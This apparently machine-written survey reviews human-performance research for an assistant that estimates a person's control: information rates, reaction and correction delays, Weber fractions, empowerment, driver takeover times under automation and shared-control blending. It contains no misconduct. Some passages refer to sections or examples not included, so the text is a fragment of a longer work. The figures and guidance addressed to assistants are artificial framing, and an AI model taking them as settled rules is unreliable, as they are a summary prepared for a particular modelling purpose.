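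Zheng and Meister report 10 to 12 bits per second for Fitts' tasks, about twice what Pino and colleagues measured with a mouse. Part of the difference comes from the formula, because Fitts' original index gives a difficult movement nearly one bit more than the later form does.

In an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Meister explained the figure by saying that a typist could produce about 1,000 (roughly 2¹⁰) different strings of letters in the next second.

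Any such count depends on deciding which differences matter. If someone holds a key down for 91 milliseconds instead of 92, the text doesn't change, so Zheng and Meister treat the difference as noise. They calculate

I = H(A) − H(A | C)

where A is the person's action in the next second and C is the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. This measures how much the situation explains what the person does. Empowerment measures how much the person's actions determine what happens later. The formula also describes what people actually did, whereas empowerment is a maximum, although using champions probably brings the two closer together.

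### The objection about unconscious control

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly in perception. They calculate that kittens raised seeing only near-vertical stripes needed to absorb only about 2 bits for their brains to adapt to their surroundings. This example doesn't answer an objection about balance.

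Control theory supports Sauerbrei's point. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) restates a known result for unstable linear systems without noise. To stabilize such a system, a controller needs information at a rate greater than the sum of the system's positive eigenvalues, which are the rates at which errors grow without correction.

A standing person can be crudely modelled as a rigid rod balanced on its end, with its weight 1 metre above the ground. The rod's tilt grows exponentially at a rate of √9.8, or about 3.1 per second, so keeping it upright takes at least 4.5 bits per second. People can fall forwards or sideways, which doubles the minimum to 9 bits per second, nearly as much as Zheng and Meister's figure for all behaviour. Yet people can stand and type at the same time. Springy ankles would lower this estimate, while noise and the need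 for precision would raise it.

Both sides can be right because they count different things. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes someone turning one face of a Rubik's cube. The person makes one choice, which face to turn, and the fingers, spinal cord and sense of touch handle the grip, force and corrections. Zheng and Meister's rate counts only the choice.

The information rate may not be constant even within a conscious task. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) separates the information people use to follow a moving target into a predictable part and a part that corrects errors. The error-correcting part increased with task difficulty. Lam and Zénon argue that earlier evidence for a constant rate came from simple tasks with a fixed set of choices.

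### Matching the rate to the option

For a single aimed movement, such as pressing a button before it disappears, an assistant should use the person's own times on that device. If it has none, it can use throughput from a similar group of people, calculated with the effective width. The 10 bits per second figure would be far too high for a headband user. Over ten seconds it gives 100 bits, while a throughput of 0.4 bits per second gives 4 bits, enough to choose one of 16 targets.

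The time a person needs for a long sequence of deliberate choices, such as writing a message or working through menus, depends on both the device and how fast they can decide. Suppose someone goes through three menus, each with eight equally likely items on 4 cm buttons 16 cm apart. The choices total 9 bits, which would take about a second at 10 bits per second. Pointing to the items takes 1.4 seconds at a throughput of 5 bits per second and 17 seconds at 0.4. The device limits the slower person, so a better device, such as an implanted interface, could give them many more options. Jiang expects such gains to shrink once the device can keep up with how fast a person forms the next choice.

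When a device is fast, counting its inputs overstates how much a person can choose in the time available, so 49 bits for ten keystrokes is too high. A fast typist can still type something unlikely, such as a random password, if they have more time.

Neither figure suits steering, balancing or following a moving object. These tasks don't consist of separate choices, and the information they need depends on how fast errors grow and how soon the person can respond. An assistant shouldn't count each small correction of posture as an option, because the person doesn't choose between them, but it shouldn't suppress them as noise either. A support frame that held someone's ankles rigid could make them fall, even though it would remove none of the choices that Zheng and Meister count.

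## Laboratory measurements of reaction delay and perceptual limits

Steering, balancing and following a moving object all depend on how soon a person can respond and whether they notice a change. Delays measured in the laboratory range from about 25 milliseconds for an arm reflex to half a second or more for choosing between several responses. An assistant that uses one reaction time for everything will therefore misjudge many options.

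### Reacting to one signal

Simple reaction time is how long a person takes to make a response they have already decided on, such as pressing a button when a light appears. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested 1,469 New Zealanders aged 18 to 65. A bull's-eye appeared on the left or right side of a screen 120 times, at intervals of 1 to 1.8 seconds, and participants clicked a mouse as fast as they could each time. The average was 231 milliseconds, or about 213 after subtracting the delay from the screen and mouse.

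Woods and colleagues list other computer-based studies with average reaction times from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, and slow equipment may explain part of the spread. An assistant should use the figure for the person's own device without subtracting equipment delay, because the person can't react until the screen shows them something.

Age made little difference. Reaction time rose by 0.55 milliseconds a year, so a typical 60-year-old was about 22 milliseconds slower than a 20-year-old. An individual's reaction time varied more than that from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. If the times followed a bell curve, someone with an average of 231 milliseconds would need about 300 to respond in time on 95% of attempts. Real reaction times usually include some very slow ones, so the time needed is higher. Participants also knew that a signal was coming within two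 seconds, and people at home usually don't have that warning.

People react faster to touch. Codol, Kashefi and colleagues (2023), in *Sensorimotor feedback loops are selectively sensitive to reward*, used a small nudge at the shoulder as the signal to straighten the elbow. The arm muscles became active 147 milliseconds after the nudge on average, or 135 milliseconds when participants could earn money by moving quickly. Muscles become active before the hand moves, which explains part of the difference from the button test.

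### Choosing between responses

Reacting takes longer when the person must first work out which response to make. In 1885 Julius Merkel asked people to rest their ten fingers on keys and lift the one that matched a numeral. William Hick analysed Merkel's data and his own in 1952 and found that reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of alternatives. This is now called the Hick–Hyman law:

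reaction time = a + b log₂ N

N is the number of equally likely alternatives, a is the time taken by everything except the choice, and b is the extra time per bit. *Information Theory and Cognition* explains that Hick used N + 1 instead of N because he counted "no signal" as another possibility. Ray Hyman found that the probabilities of the signals also matter, so the general form replaces log₂ N with the entropy of those probabilities.

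Under Hick's law, average reaction time is a + bH, where H is the entropy of the signal in bits. Suppose a is 200 milliseconds and b is 150 milliseconds per bit, a common textbook value. Responding to one of four equally likely lights then takes 500 milliseconds, and responding to one of sixteen takes 800. If one of the four lights comes on 85% of the time and the others 5% each, the entropy is 0.85 bits and the average time falls to about 330 milliseconds.

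With these numbers, choosing from one panel of sixteen items is faster than choosing from two successive panels of four, which takes 1,000 milliseconds. Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?*, argue that the law counts against the popular design rule that "less is better". They also think the law rarely matters in practice, because choice reaction time is often roughly constant in interface tasks. Other factors, such as visual search, may affect the time more.

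The value of b also depends on practice. When there are fewer alternatives, each one comes up more often and more recently. *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* (van 't Wout, 2017) held frequency and recency constant for some signals, and the effect of the number of alternatives on those signals shrank by about two-thirds. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites studies in which the effect disappeared in well-trained people. Reaction times from someone's first week with a panel therefore poorly predict their times after a year.

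Like throughput, 1/b (6.7 bits per second here) is not a channel capacity. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes Donald Laming's objection that these experiments present one signal at a time, so people can't use the coding over many signals that Shannon's theorem depends on. The law can still help an assistant decide whether a person has time to choose.

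### Correcting a hand that is already moving

Codol and colleagues also measured how quickly people correct a movement. A robot pushed the participant's arm inward or outward while electrodes recorded the muscles. To time each response, the researchers compared two kinds of trial and looked for when the muscle activity began to differ. After about 25 milliseconds, a reflex that runs through the spinal cord resisted the push, whatever the person was trying to do. A response that took the target into account followed after about 50 milliseconds. Money made this later response stronger but no faster. Signals need about 20 milliseconds to reach the brain's sensory cortex and 20 to return, so little of the 50 milliseconds could be cut.

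Corrections based on sight are slower. *How the timing of visual feedback influences goal-directed arm movements* (Brenner, van Straaten and colleagues, 2023) puts the delay at 100 milliseconds or more. *Sensory Prediction of Limb Movement Is Critical for Automatic Online Control* cites values of 100 to 150 milliseconds when the target jumps. In *Visual Online Control of Goal-Directed Aiming Movements in Children*, adults took 231 to 260 milliseconds to respond when the cursor jumped. The tasks differ, and the methods of detecting the start of a correction may differ too. An assistant without data on the person should therefore try the whole range from 100 to 250 milliseconds.

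Devices add their own delay. Brenner and colleagues asked 20 people to move a cursor 11.8 cm to a 1.3 cm target as quickly as possible, and delayed the cursor by between 8 and 95 milliseconds. Movements took longer as the delay grew. People overshot only slightly more often, but each overshoot added more time because they noticed it later. With the longest delays, they slowed down in the second half of the movement.

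In a second experiment, the cursor appeared for only 4 milliseconds in every 50. This slowed people as much as a delay of about 80 milliseconds, although the cursor's position was never that far out of date.

An assistant that filters out tremor also adds delay. Averaging the last 100 milliseconds of hand movement makes the cursor steadier but delays it by about 50 milliseconds, so the person corrects it later.

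### A second response soon after the first

When two signals come close together, people respond late to the second, an effect psychologists call the psychological refractory period. On the simplest account, the second response has to wait until the person has chosen the first. If the refractory period is 250 milliseconds and the signals are 100 milliseconds apart, the second response starts 150 milliseconds later than it otherwise would.

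van de Kamp, Gawthrop and colleagues (2013), in *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control*, measured this in 13 people who used a joystick to make one dot follow another that jumped sideways. The refractory period was 250 milliseconds when the joystick set the dot's position, 350 when it set the dot's velocity and 550 when it set its acceleration. In the velocity and acceleration versions, the delay appeared only if the second jump reversed the direction of the first. Making the dot unstable, so that it drifted away like a person starting to fall, didn't lengthen the period.

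Researchers disagree about the cause of the delay. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* describes one view, that people can select only one response at a time, and another, that they choose to handle the tasks in turn. If the second view is right, training might shorten the delay.

van de Kamp and colleagues interpret their results as support for an older idea from Kenneth Craik. He proposed that people control things through a series of short actions, two or three a second, each planned from the latest information and then carried out without feedback. If so, an option that needs two separate decisions within a quarter of a second is not usable for most people, however steady their hands.

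### What delay does to a fine-grained sequence

If the steps of a sequence are shorter than the feedback delay, the person starts each step before they can respond to the result of the last one. The steps run open-loop, and their errors add up.

Suppose a sequence has ten steps with independent errors, each with standard deviation σ. The variances add to 10σ², so the final position has a standard deviation of √10 σ, or about 3.2σ. If the person can pause after the fifth step, see where they are and use the sixth to cancel the error so far, only the errors of the last five steps remain, and the standard deviation falls to √5 σ, or about 2.2σ.

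More generally, if a person's information is d steps old, they can't yet have corrected the errors of those d steps or of the current one:

final spread = σ √(d + 1)

This holds until d + 1 reaches the number of steps in the sequence. The table applies it to ten steps without pauses. The percentages show how often the person would end inside a 1 cm target if σ were 0.3 cm.

| Length of each step | Corrections take 100 ms | Corrections take 250 ms |
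|---|---|---|
| 25 ms | 2.2σ (54%) | 3.2σ (40%) |
| 50 ms | 1.7σ (66%) | 2.4σ (50%) |
| 100 ms | 1.4σ (76%) | 2.0σ (60%) |

If an assistant simulates the person in 25-millisecond steps and lets the simulated person see the result of each step immediately, it computes a spread of 1σ and a success rate of 90%. At a threshold of 90%, it would count the sequence as a usable option, even though the real person would succeed about half the time.

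The calculation also assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. If someone always moves slightly too far, the errors add up in full, so ten steps produce ten times the error of one.

### Differences people cannot perceive

A person can correct an error only if they can perceive it. The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that someone detects reliably. To measure it, experimenters present pairs of stimuli, such as two weights, and ask which is greater. They often set the threshold at the point where the person is right 75% of the time, halfway between chance and perfect accuracy.

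According to Weber's law, this difference is a constant fraction of the starting value:

ΔI = k × I

Weber's law is ΔI = kI, where I is the size of the stimulus, ΔI is the just-noticeable difference and k is the Weber fraction. Typical values of k are 7% to 10% for force, 5% to 10% for time intervals of around a second and a few per cent for lengths judged by eye. The law breaks down for very faint stimuli, where k rises.

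Weber's law doesn't work well for the felt position of a limb, because a joint angle has no natural zero. People can typically feel a change of about 2 degrees at the elbow, which moves a fingertip 40 cm away by 1.4 cm. Someone using the touch dial with 1 cm sectors without looking may therefore not know which sector they pressed.

Perception can limit how precisely a person uses a control more than movement does. The earlier count of 15 levels for the force-sensitive control, with motor noise of 5%, assumed that the device read the force exactly. If the person can only feel the force, and their Weber fraction is 10%, their perception adds about 10% noise. The combined noise is about 11%, which leaves only seven distinct levels. Showing the force on a screen would restore most or all of the lost levels without reducing motor noise.

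A person can't reliably feel the difference between holding a button for 1 second and for 1.05 seconds. A device that gives those two presses different meanings effectively offers one option to someone relying only on their sense of time.

### Measuring at the senses or in the world

Empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues define it, measures only effects that the agent's sensors register, so splitting an outcome into versions that a person can't tell apart doesn't increase it. Empowerment measured this way can't exceed empowerment measured from the true state of the world, because the senses can lose but not add information about what a person did.

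The difference between control over an outcome and control over what a person perceives matters when the outcome has effects they don't perceive. Suppose a medicine pump has eight dose settings that never fail, but the patient can feel only whether the dose was in the lower or upper half. The patient has 3 bits of control over the dose delivered but only 1 bit over what they feel. An assistant that maximises control over what the patient feels could remove six of the settings without lowering that figure, even if the difference between neighbouring doses affected the patient's health.

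A measure based on the true state can overstate a person's control. A pump with 1,000 settings would score almost 10 bits, even though the patient couldn't tell most of them apart or notice a wrong one. They could still choose a dose on purpose if a doctor told them the number, but they couldn't find the right dose by trial and error.

An assistant could calculate a person's control over both the true state and what they sense, and treat a large gap between the two figures as a reason to give the person better information. If the pump displayed the dose, both figures would be 3 bits. When the assistant can't close the gap, the figure for the true state is the safer basis for deciding what to take away, because it still includes differences that could harm the person. The figure for what they sense is better for predicting which mistakes they will catch themselves.

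### Steering a car on a phone

The first section described an experiment in which Trendafilov and Murray-Smith compared computed empowerment with how well people steered. To handle delay, they calculated where the car might be now, given the last position shown and the commands sent since, and then where the next command might take it:

p(x′ | a) = Σₓ p(x | last position shown, commands since) × p(x′ | x, a)

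Here x is the car's current position, x′ is its next position and a is the next command. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a to x′.

Without noise, the past commands determine the car's position exactly, so a constant delay adds no uncertainty. Noise accumulates with every step of delay. In the study, it moved the car with a standard deviation of 5 pixels per step, the same distance that a left or right command moved it. After a delay of ten steps, the next position includes eleven steps of noise, so its standard deviation is 5√11, or about 17 pixels.

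The twelve participants, aged 18 to 48, steered the car along its moving road with a touch area on a Nokia phone. The program ran at 33 steps a second. Touching the left, middle or right of the area moved the car 5 pixels left, kept it still or moved it 5 pixels right. The phone beeped when the car left the road. The display hid the car's exact position in a cloud of points, which was wider in the condition with delay. After training, each person steered for two minutes in each of three conditions:

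| Condition | Computed empowerment | Most preferred by | Least preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 1.10 nats | 9 people | 1 person |
| Noise | 0.34 nats | 3 people | 4 people |
| Noise and a ten-step delay | 0.04 nats | nobody | 7 people |

People steered best without disturbance, leaving the road less often and spending less time off it. With noise and delay, they felt significantly less certain of the car's location than in the other two conditions, and they rated their own performance lower than without disturbance. Frustration differed significantly between the conditions and, on average, rose as empowerment fell.

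Trendafilov's doctoral thesis, *An information-theoretic account of human–computer interaction* (2017), reports that empowerment correlated with time off the road (−0.47), perceived uncertainty (−0.55) and frustration (−0.33). The p-values match a calculation that treats all 36 sessions as independent, but the sessions came from only 12 people, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. With just three conditions, the study can't separate empowerment from any other measure that would rank the conditions in the same order.

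Empowerment was almost 90% lower with noise and delay than with noise alone, but people steered about equally well in both conditions. One reason may be that the empowerment estimates cover a single step of 0.03 seconds. If a person holds one direction for ten steps, the car moves 50 pixels, which is much easier to distinguish from the noise. By a rough calculation, their choice of direction then carries at least 1.2 bits with noise alone and at least 0.9 bits with noise and delay, a much smaller difference.

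Another reason may be that the calculation leaves out the participants' own delay, which Trendafilov estimated from the recordings at 300 to 500 milliseconds for most people. Adding 400 milliseconds to the model would lower the one-step figures to nearly equal values, about 0.03 nats with noise and 0.02 with noise and delay. The undisturbed figure would stay at 1.10 for everyone, since delay does not lower it without noise. But in that condition the two slowest participants, with delays of about 600 milliseconds, followed the road worst, and one of the fastest, at about 200, did much better. The measure therefore misses a limit that affects their steering.

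The noise was also artificial. The phone added it to the car's position after the person touched the control, and the calculation treated each touch as the intended command. Most participants couldn't feel the borders between the three parts of the touch area, and a few rarely used the middle one. Nobody measured how often participants touched the wrong part, so the empowerment figures leave out their own motor noise as well as their delay.

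## Driving studies of how long people need to take back control

A car that drives itself part of the time relies on its driver to take back control when needed. The steering wheel and pedals are always within reach, so an assistant that counted the driver's controls would always include taking over as an option. But the driver can use that option only if they can complete the handoff in the time the situation allows.

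SAE International, a standards body, defines levels of driving automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in whenever necessary. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film but has to resume control when the car issues a takeover request. Takeover time is the time from that request until the driver acts on the controls. The time budget is the time from the request until the car reaches a situation it can't handle, such as a blocked lane.

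### The stages of a takeover

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) describe several stages in taking back control in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The driver notices the request, works out what it means, chooses a response, moves their hands and feet to the controls, and then steers or brakes. Researchers can time when the driver's eyes reach the road and when their hands reach the wheel. The stages overlap, because a driver can grab the wheel while still looking for the reason for the request.

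Studies differ on when a takeover ends. Some measure until the driver's hands touch the wheel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, instead uses the driver's first conscious input, usually a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%. It cites evidence that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is partly a reflex. Having hands on the wheel is therefore weak evidence that the driver knows what to do next.

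### How long the first action takes

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control without time pressure, as when a car approaches a planned motorway exit. Most earlier experiments had made drivers hurry. Twenty-six people sat in a stationary Jaguar with a road projected around it, and the simulated car drove at 70 mph in moderate traffic. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice and an icon told them to take back control or hand it over. They were to comply only when they felt safe. They watched the road during one drive and read a magazine during another.

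Drivers took a median of 4.6 seconds to take back control when they were watching the road (range 2.0 to 25.8) and 6.1 seconds when they were reading a magazine (range 3.2 to 21.0). In the doctoral thesis *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, which describes the experiment in full, Eriksson (2017) suggests that readers needed time to put the magazine down and may also have chosen to wait until they had switched tasks.

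The simulated car gave up control only when the driver pressed a button on a tablet, so the times include finding the button but no steering or braking. The frequent requests probably made drivers faster than they would be after an hour of uneventful motorway driving, but drivers who were free to wait may have taken longer than they needed.

Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. To find out what makes takeovers slower or faster, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

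| Change in conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A request, instead of no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration, instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

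The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even though some studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. They suggest that older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously.

Drivers also took longer to take over when they had more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a driver's ability to act quickly from their motivation to do so. With time to spare, people check the mirrors and adjust their seat before they take over. An assistant would underestimate how fast someone can act in an emergency if it recorded their times only in relaxed handoffs, and how long they need for a careful handoff if it recorded only emergencies.

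The average of 2.72 seconds is also probably too low for ordinary drivers. Studies usually leave out people who never reacted, and in most of them each participant took over more than once, and people get faster with repetition. An owner who hasn't had to take over in months is more like a participant on their first trial.

### Simulators and real roads

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Eriksson repeated the unhurried experiment with 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S on two English motorways. They took a median of 3.1 seconds to resume control (range 1.2 to 15.4), compared with 4.6 in the simulator. Real danger may have made them quicker, but they could also brake, steer or push a stalk beside the wheel, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen. The Tesla drivers also had extra driver training and previous experience with driver-assistance systems.

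Eriksson argues that simulators are still valid for comparing conditions, partly because times in the simulator and on the road had a correlation of 0.97. He calculated this by matching drivers by age, sex and experience, then sorting each set of times from shortest to longest. Any two sorted lists will have a positive correlation, usually a high one. The result therefore shows that the two distributions have similar shapes, not that someone who is slow in the simulator would be slow on the road.

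Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and contrast it with the 2.72 seconds from mostly simulated driving. The drivers in manufacturers' reports are often professionals, such as Google's test drivers, who averaged 0.84 seconds over 272 events. Their times are a poor guide to how quickly a car's owner would take back control while reading.

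### From the first action to stable control

Drivers are often still in danger when they begin to act. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, analysed 6,206 takeovers from Level 2 systems on real roads, excluding those made to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

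When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. In the closing cases, the median time for the conflict to end was 2.1 seconds, and about a quarter of conflicts had not ended within five seconds.

Time to collision can fall even when a driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of 3 seconds. If the driver immediately brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the time to collision first falls to about 2.2 seconds, but they will avoid the other car with 5 metres to spare. The longer the driver waits, the harder they must brake. To avoid a crash, they need at least 2.5 metres per second squared if they start after one second, 5 after two seconds and 10 after 2.5 seconds, which is about the limit of what a car can do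 on a dry road.

The road data also can't show how often people fail to take over, because the set includes only takeovers that happened. Many of these drivers had probably noticed the problem themselves. Wang and Zhou found that drivers were more likely to step in when the car was closing faster than the researchers' model of human braking predicted.

Steering can take much longer to recover. Eriksson describes a 1998 study by Desmond and colleagues in which drivers steered less accurately for the first 20 seconds after automation failed than they did when correcting for a gust of wind in manual driving. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 40 seconds to regain stable control. These drivers got no advance request to take over, so the figure may be too high for a well-signalled handoff. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note in *Automation Aftereffects* that these after-effects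 were found in simulator studies and that it isn't known how far they extend to real driving.

*Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report for the UK government, cites studies in which drivers needed between 3 and 20 seconds to regain awareness of the traffic after a request to take back control. Simple perception returned quickly, while more complex understanding took longer.

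Drivers who take back control faster can drive worse afterward. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers responded after an average of 2.1 seconds when they had a 5-second budget and 2.9 seconds when they had 7. With the shorter budget they braked harshly, changed lanes abruptly and made unnecessary full stops. In a review of 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and steering, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes, according to a summary by NRSO, a road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens. Urgent situations probably cause both the fast responses and the crashes, so the correlation doesn't mean that drivers should respond more slowly.

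### Why the average misleads

Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. Researchers often model them with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Suppose, hypothetically, that the median is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5. About 8% of drivers then need more than 5 seconds, and about 2% need more than 7. The mean is 2.8 seconds, and a car that allowed only that long would leave 40% of drivers too little time to begin taking control.

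If 2% of responses are late and a driver has 7 seconds to take back control once a week, the chance of at least one late response in a year is nearly two-thirds, assuming each handoff is independent.

Small changes in the typical takeover time also have large effects on the share of very slow drivers. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, holding a device multiplies the average takeover time by about 1.26. If the median rises from 2.5 to 3.15 seconds and the shape of the distribution stays the same, the share of drivers who need more than 7 seconds rises from 2% to 5.5%. This assumes that the spread grows with the median, which is reasonable because the mean and standard deviation had a correlation of 0.82 across the studies.

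Very late responses may be more common than this model predicts. A log-normal curve fitted to the middle half of the times of drivers who were reading in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment predicts that about 4% need more than 10 seconds. It also predicts a time as long as 21 seconds only about once in 100,000 takeovers, yet one occurred among roughly 300. An assistant that estimated the chance of a very late response from typical times would underestimate it.

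### Choosing a time budget

Many studies use a budget of 7 seconds, but Liang and colleagues found recommendations ranging from 5 to 15. They propose setting the budget separately for each handoff:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to carry out a manoeuvre after the first action, and it allows for errors in the prediction. In ten studies, the recommended budget exceeded the takeover time by an average of 6.0 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But in eight of those studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the true requirement could be larger. One study that compared buffers directly found that 4 seconds was the shortest that met its limit on collisions.

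The buffer makes a large difference to which budgets are adequate. The table uses the hypothetical distribution from the previous section and requires drivers to act with at least 4 seconds to spare:

| Time budget | Drivers who act before the limit | Drivers who act with 4 seconds to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 92% | 3% |
| 7 s | 98% | 64% |
| 10 s | 99.7% | 96% |

The table assumes that the time budget doesn't affect how fast people respond. In practice they hurry when time is short, so more than 3% would probably act in time with the 5-second budget, though often harshly.

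Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond the predicted takeover time but get worse when it is much too long, perhaps because drivers treat a very early request as a false alarm. Their account is only qualitative, so it doesn't identify the best time budget. For planned handoffs, *When there is no rush to take over* (2026), a simulator study of motorway exits with 32 drivers, supports structured requests that use more than one sense.

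Some cars leave drivers far too little time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that their lane-keeping systems couldn't handle. The takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds before one car left the lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. Both times are about twice a simple reaction time. Under the hypothetical distribution, only about one driver in 700 would act within 0.56 seconds.

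### The ten seconds in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 sets international rules for automated lane keeping systems, a form of Level 3 automation. It originally limited them to 60 km/h on roads with a physical barrier between opposing directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. An amendment adopted in 2022 allows speeds up to 130 km/h.

When the driver must take back control, the system issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. Except after a severe failure, it must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before doing this. Before a planned event such as the end of a suitable road, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop in time even if the driver never responds. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, an early system approved under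 the regulation, works this way.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds, so it often can't give the driver 10 seconds' notice of an obstacle. The regulation therefore requires the car to brake or steer by itself when a collision is imminent, so that safety doesn't depend on the driver alone.

Most drivers need less than ten seconds to take a first action, but some drivers who were reading in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took longer. On real roads, drivers have needed 15 seconds or more before they looked at the road ahead as much as in normal manual driving. Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed time budget can suit every driver and situation. The regulation's ten seconds is a minimum, so a manufacturer can add time for a driver who is holding a phone. The fallback is also risky, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

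### What crash investigations show

Official investigations cover failures that experiments and takeover records tend to miss. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit emergency vehicles, road maintenance vehicles or other vehicles at the scene. It reported in 2022 that, on average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. Where video was available, the scene had been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact.

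More detailed data existed for 11 of the crashes. In all 11, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel before impact, but no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before it. Some experiments count putting hands on the wheel as a takeover, but it didn't prevent these crashes.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but that the system gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before. The safety operator, who had been looking at a phone, took the wheel a moment before the collision. Because the operator was distracted and had no earlier warning, the time that mattered for taking back control was the 0.2 seconds after the alert.

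Crash records show that a driver can have working controls, hands in the right place and several seconds of visible warning and still not take over. The records can't be used to estimate how often handoffs fail, because they leave out the successful ones.

### What an estimate of the driver's control should record

An assistant that estimates how much control a driver has should record the probability that the driver will take over effectively within the time budget, rather than whether the car has a steering wheel. The measure of effectiveness has to include the outcome, such as avoiding the obstacle and staying in a safe lane without harsh braking.

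Suppose a driver could brake, steer left, steer right or let the car carry on, and each choice led to a different result. An assistant that assumed the driver could always act in time would compute 2 bits of empowerment. Now suppose acting too late has the same result as letting the car carry on. With the success rates in the table, empowerment is 1.8 bits when the driver has 10 seconds to take over, 1.1 bits with 7 seconds and 0.05 bits with 5 seconds, even though the car's controls are the same in all three cases.

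The probability also depends on the driver's state. Liang and colleagues consider steering and pedal sensors well validated for predicting takeover time, and cameras that track the driver's gaze promising but less established. They consider heart-rate monitors and similar devices sensitive to noise and movement. If these signals showed that the driver had picked up a phone, an assistant could lower its estimate and ask for a takeover sooner.

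High reliability is hard to confirm for one driver. To show at the usual 5% significance level that a driver succeeds more than 98% of the time, an assistant would need to see about 150 handoffs in a row without a failure. For 99.7%, it would need about 1,000. Most drivers will never provide that many, so the assistant has to combine their record with data from similar drivers and leave a margin for the differences between them. Until the estimate reaches the required reliability, the car should be able to stop safely without the driver.

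## Shared-control experiments with noisy human input

In shared control, a person and a machine steer at the same time, whereas a driver who takes back the wheel gets all the control at once. For example, someone might move a robot arm with a joystick while software works out which object they want and corrects the arm's path. The rule that combines the two inputs is called arbitration. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds. The machine may hold a fixed share of control, swap control with the person at set moments, control one part of the movement (such as the angle of the gripper) or blend both commands continuously.

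Blending usually relies on a noise model, because the software has to infer the intended command from the executed action.

### From a joystick push to a blended command

The assistant starts with a list of possible goals, such as the objects on a table, and gives each one a probability. Every time the person pushes the joystick, the assistant calculates how likely that push would be if they wanted each goal, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

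new probability of a goal ∝ old probability × P(input | position, goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the assistant rescales the results to add up to 1. It then works out a command of its own, such as a movement towards the most probable goal, and sends the robot

command = (1 − assistance level) × person's input + assistance level × machine's command

The person has full control at an assistance level of 0, and the robot has full control at 1. The robot moves, the person sees the result and pushes again, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

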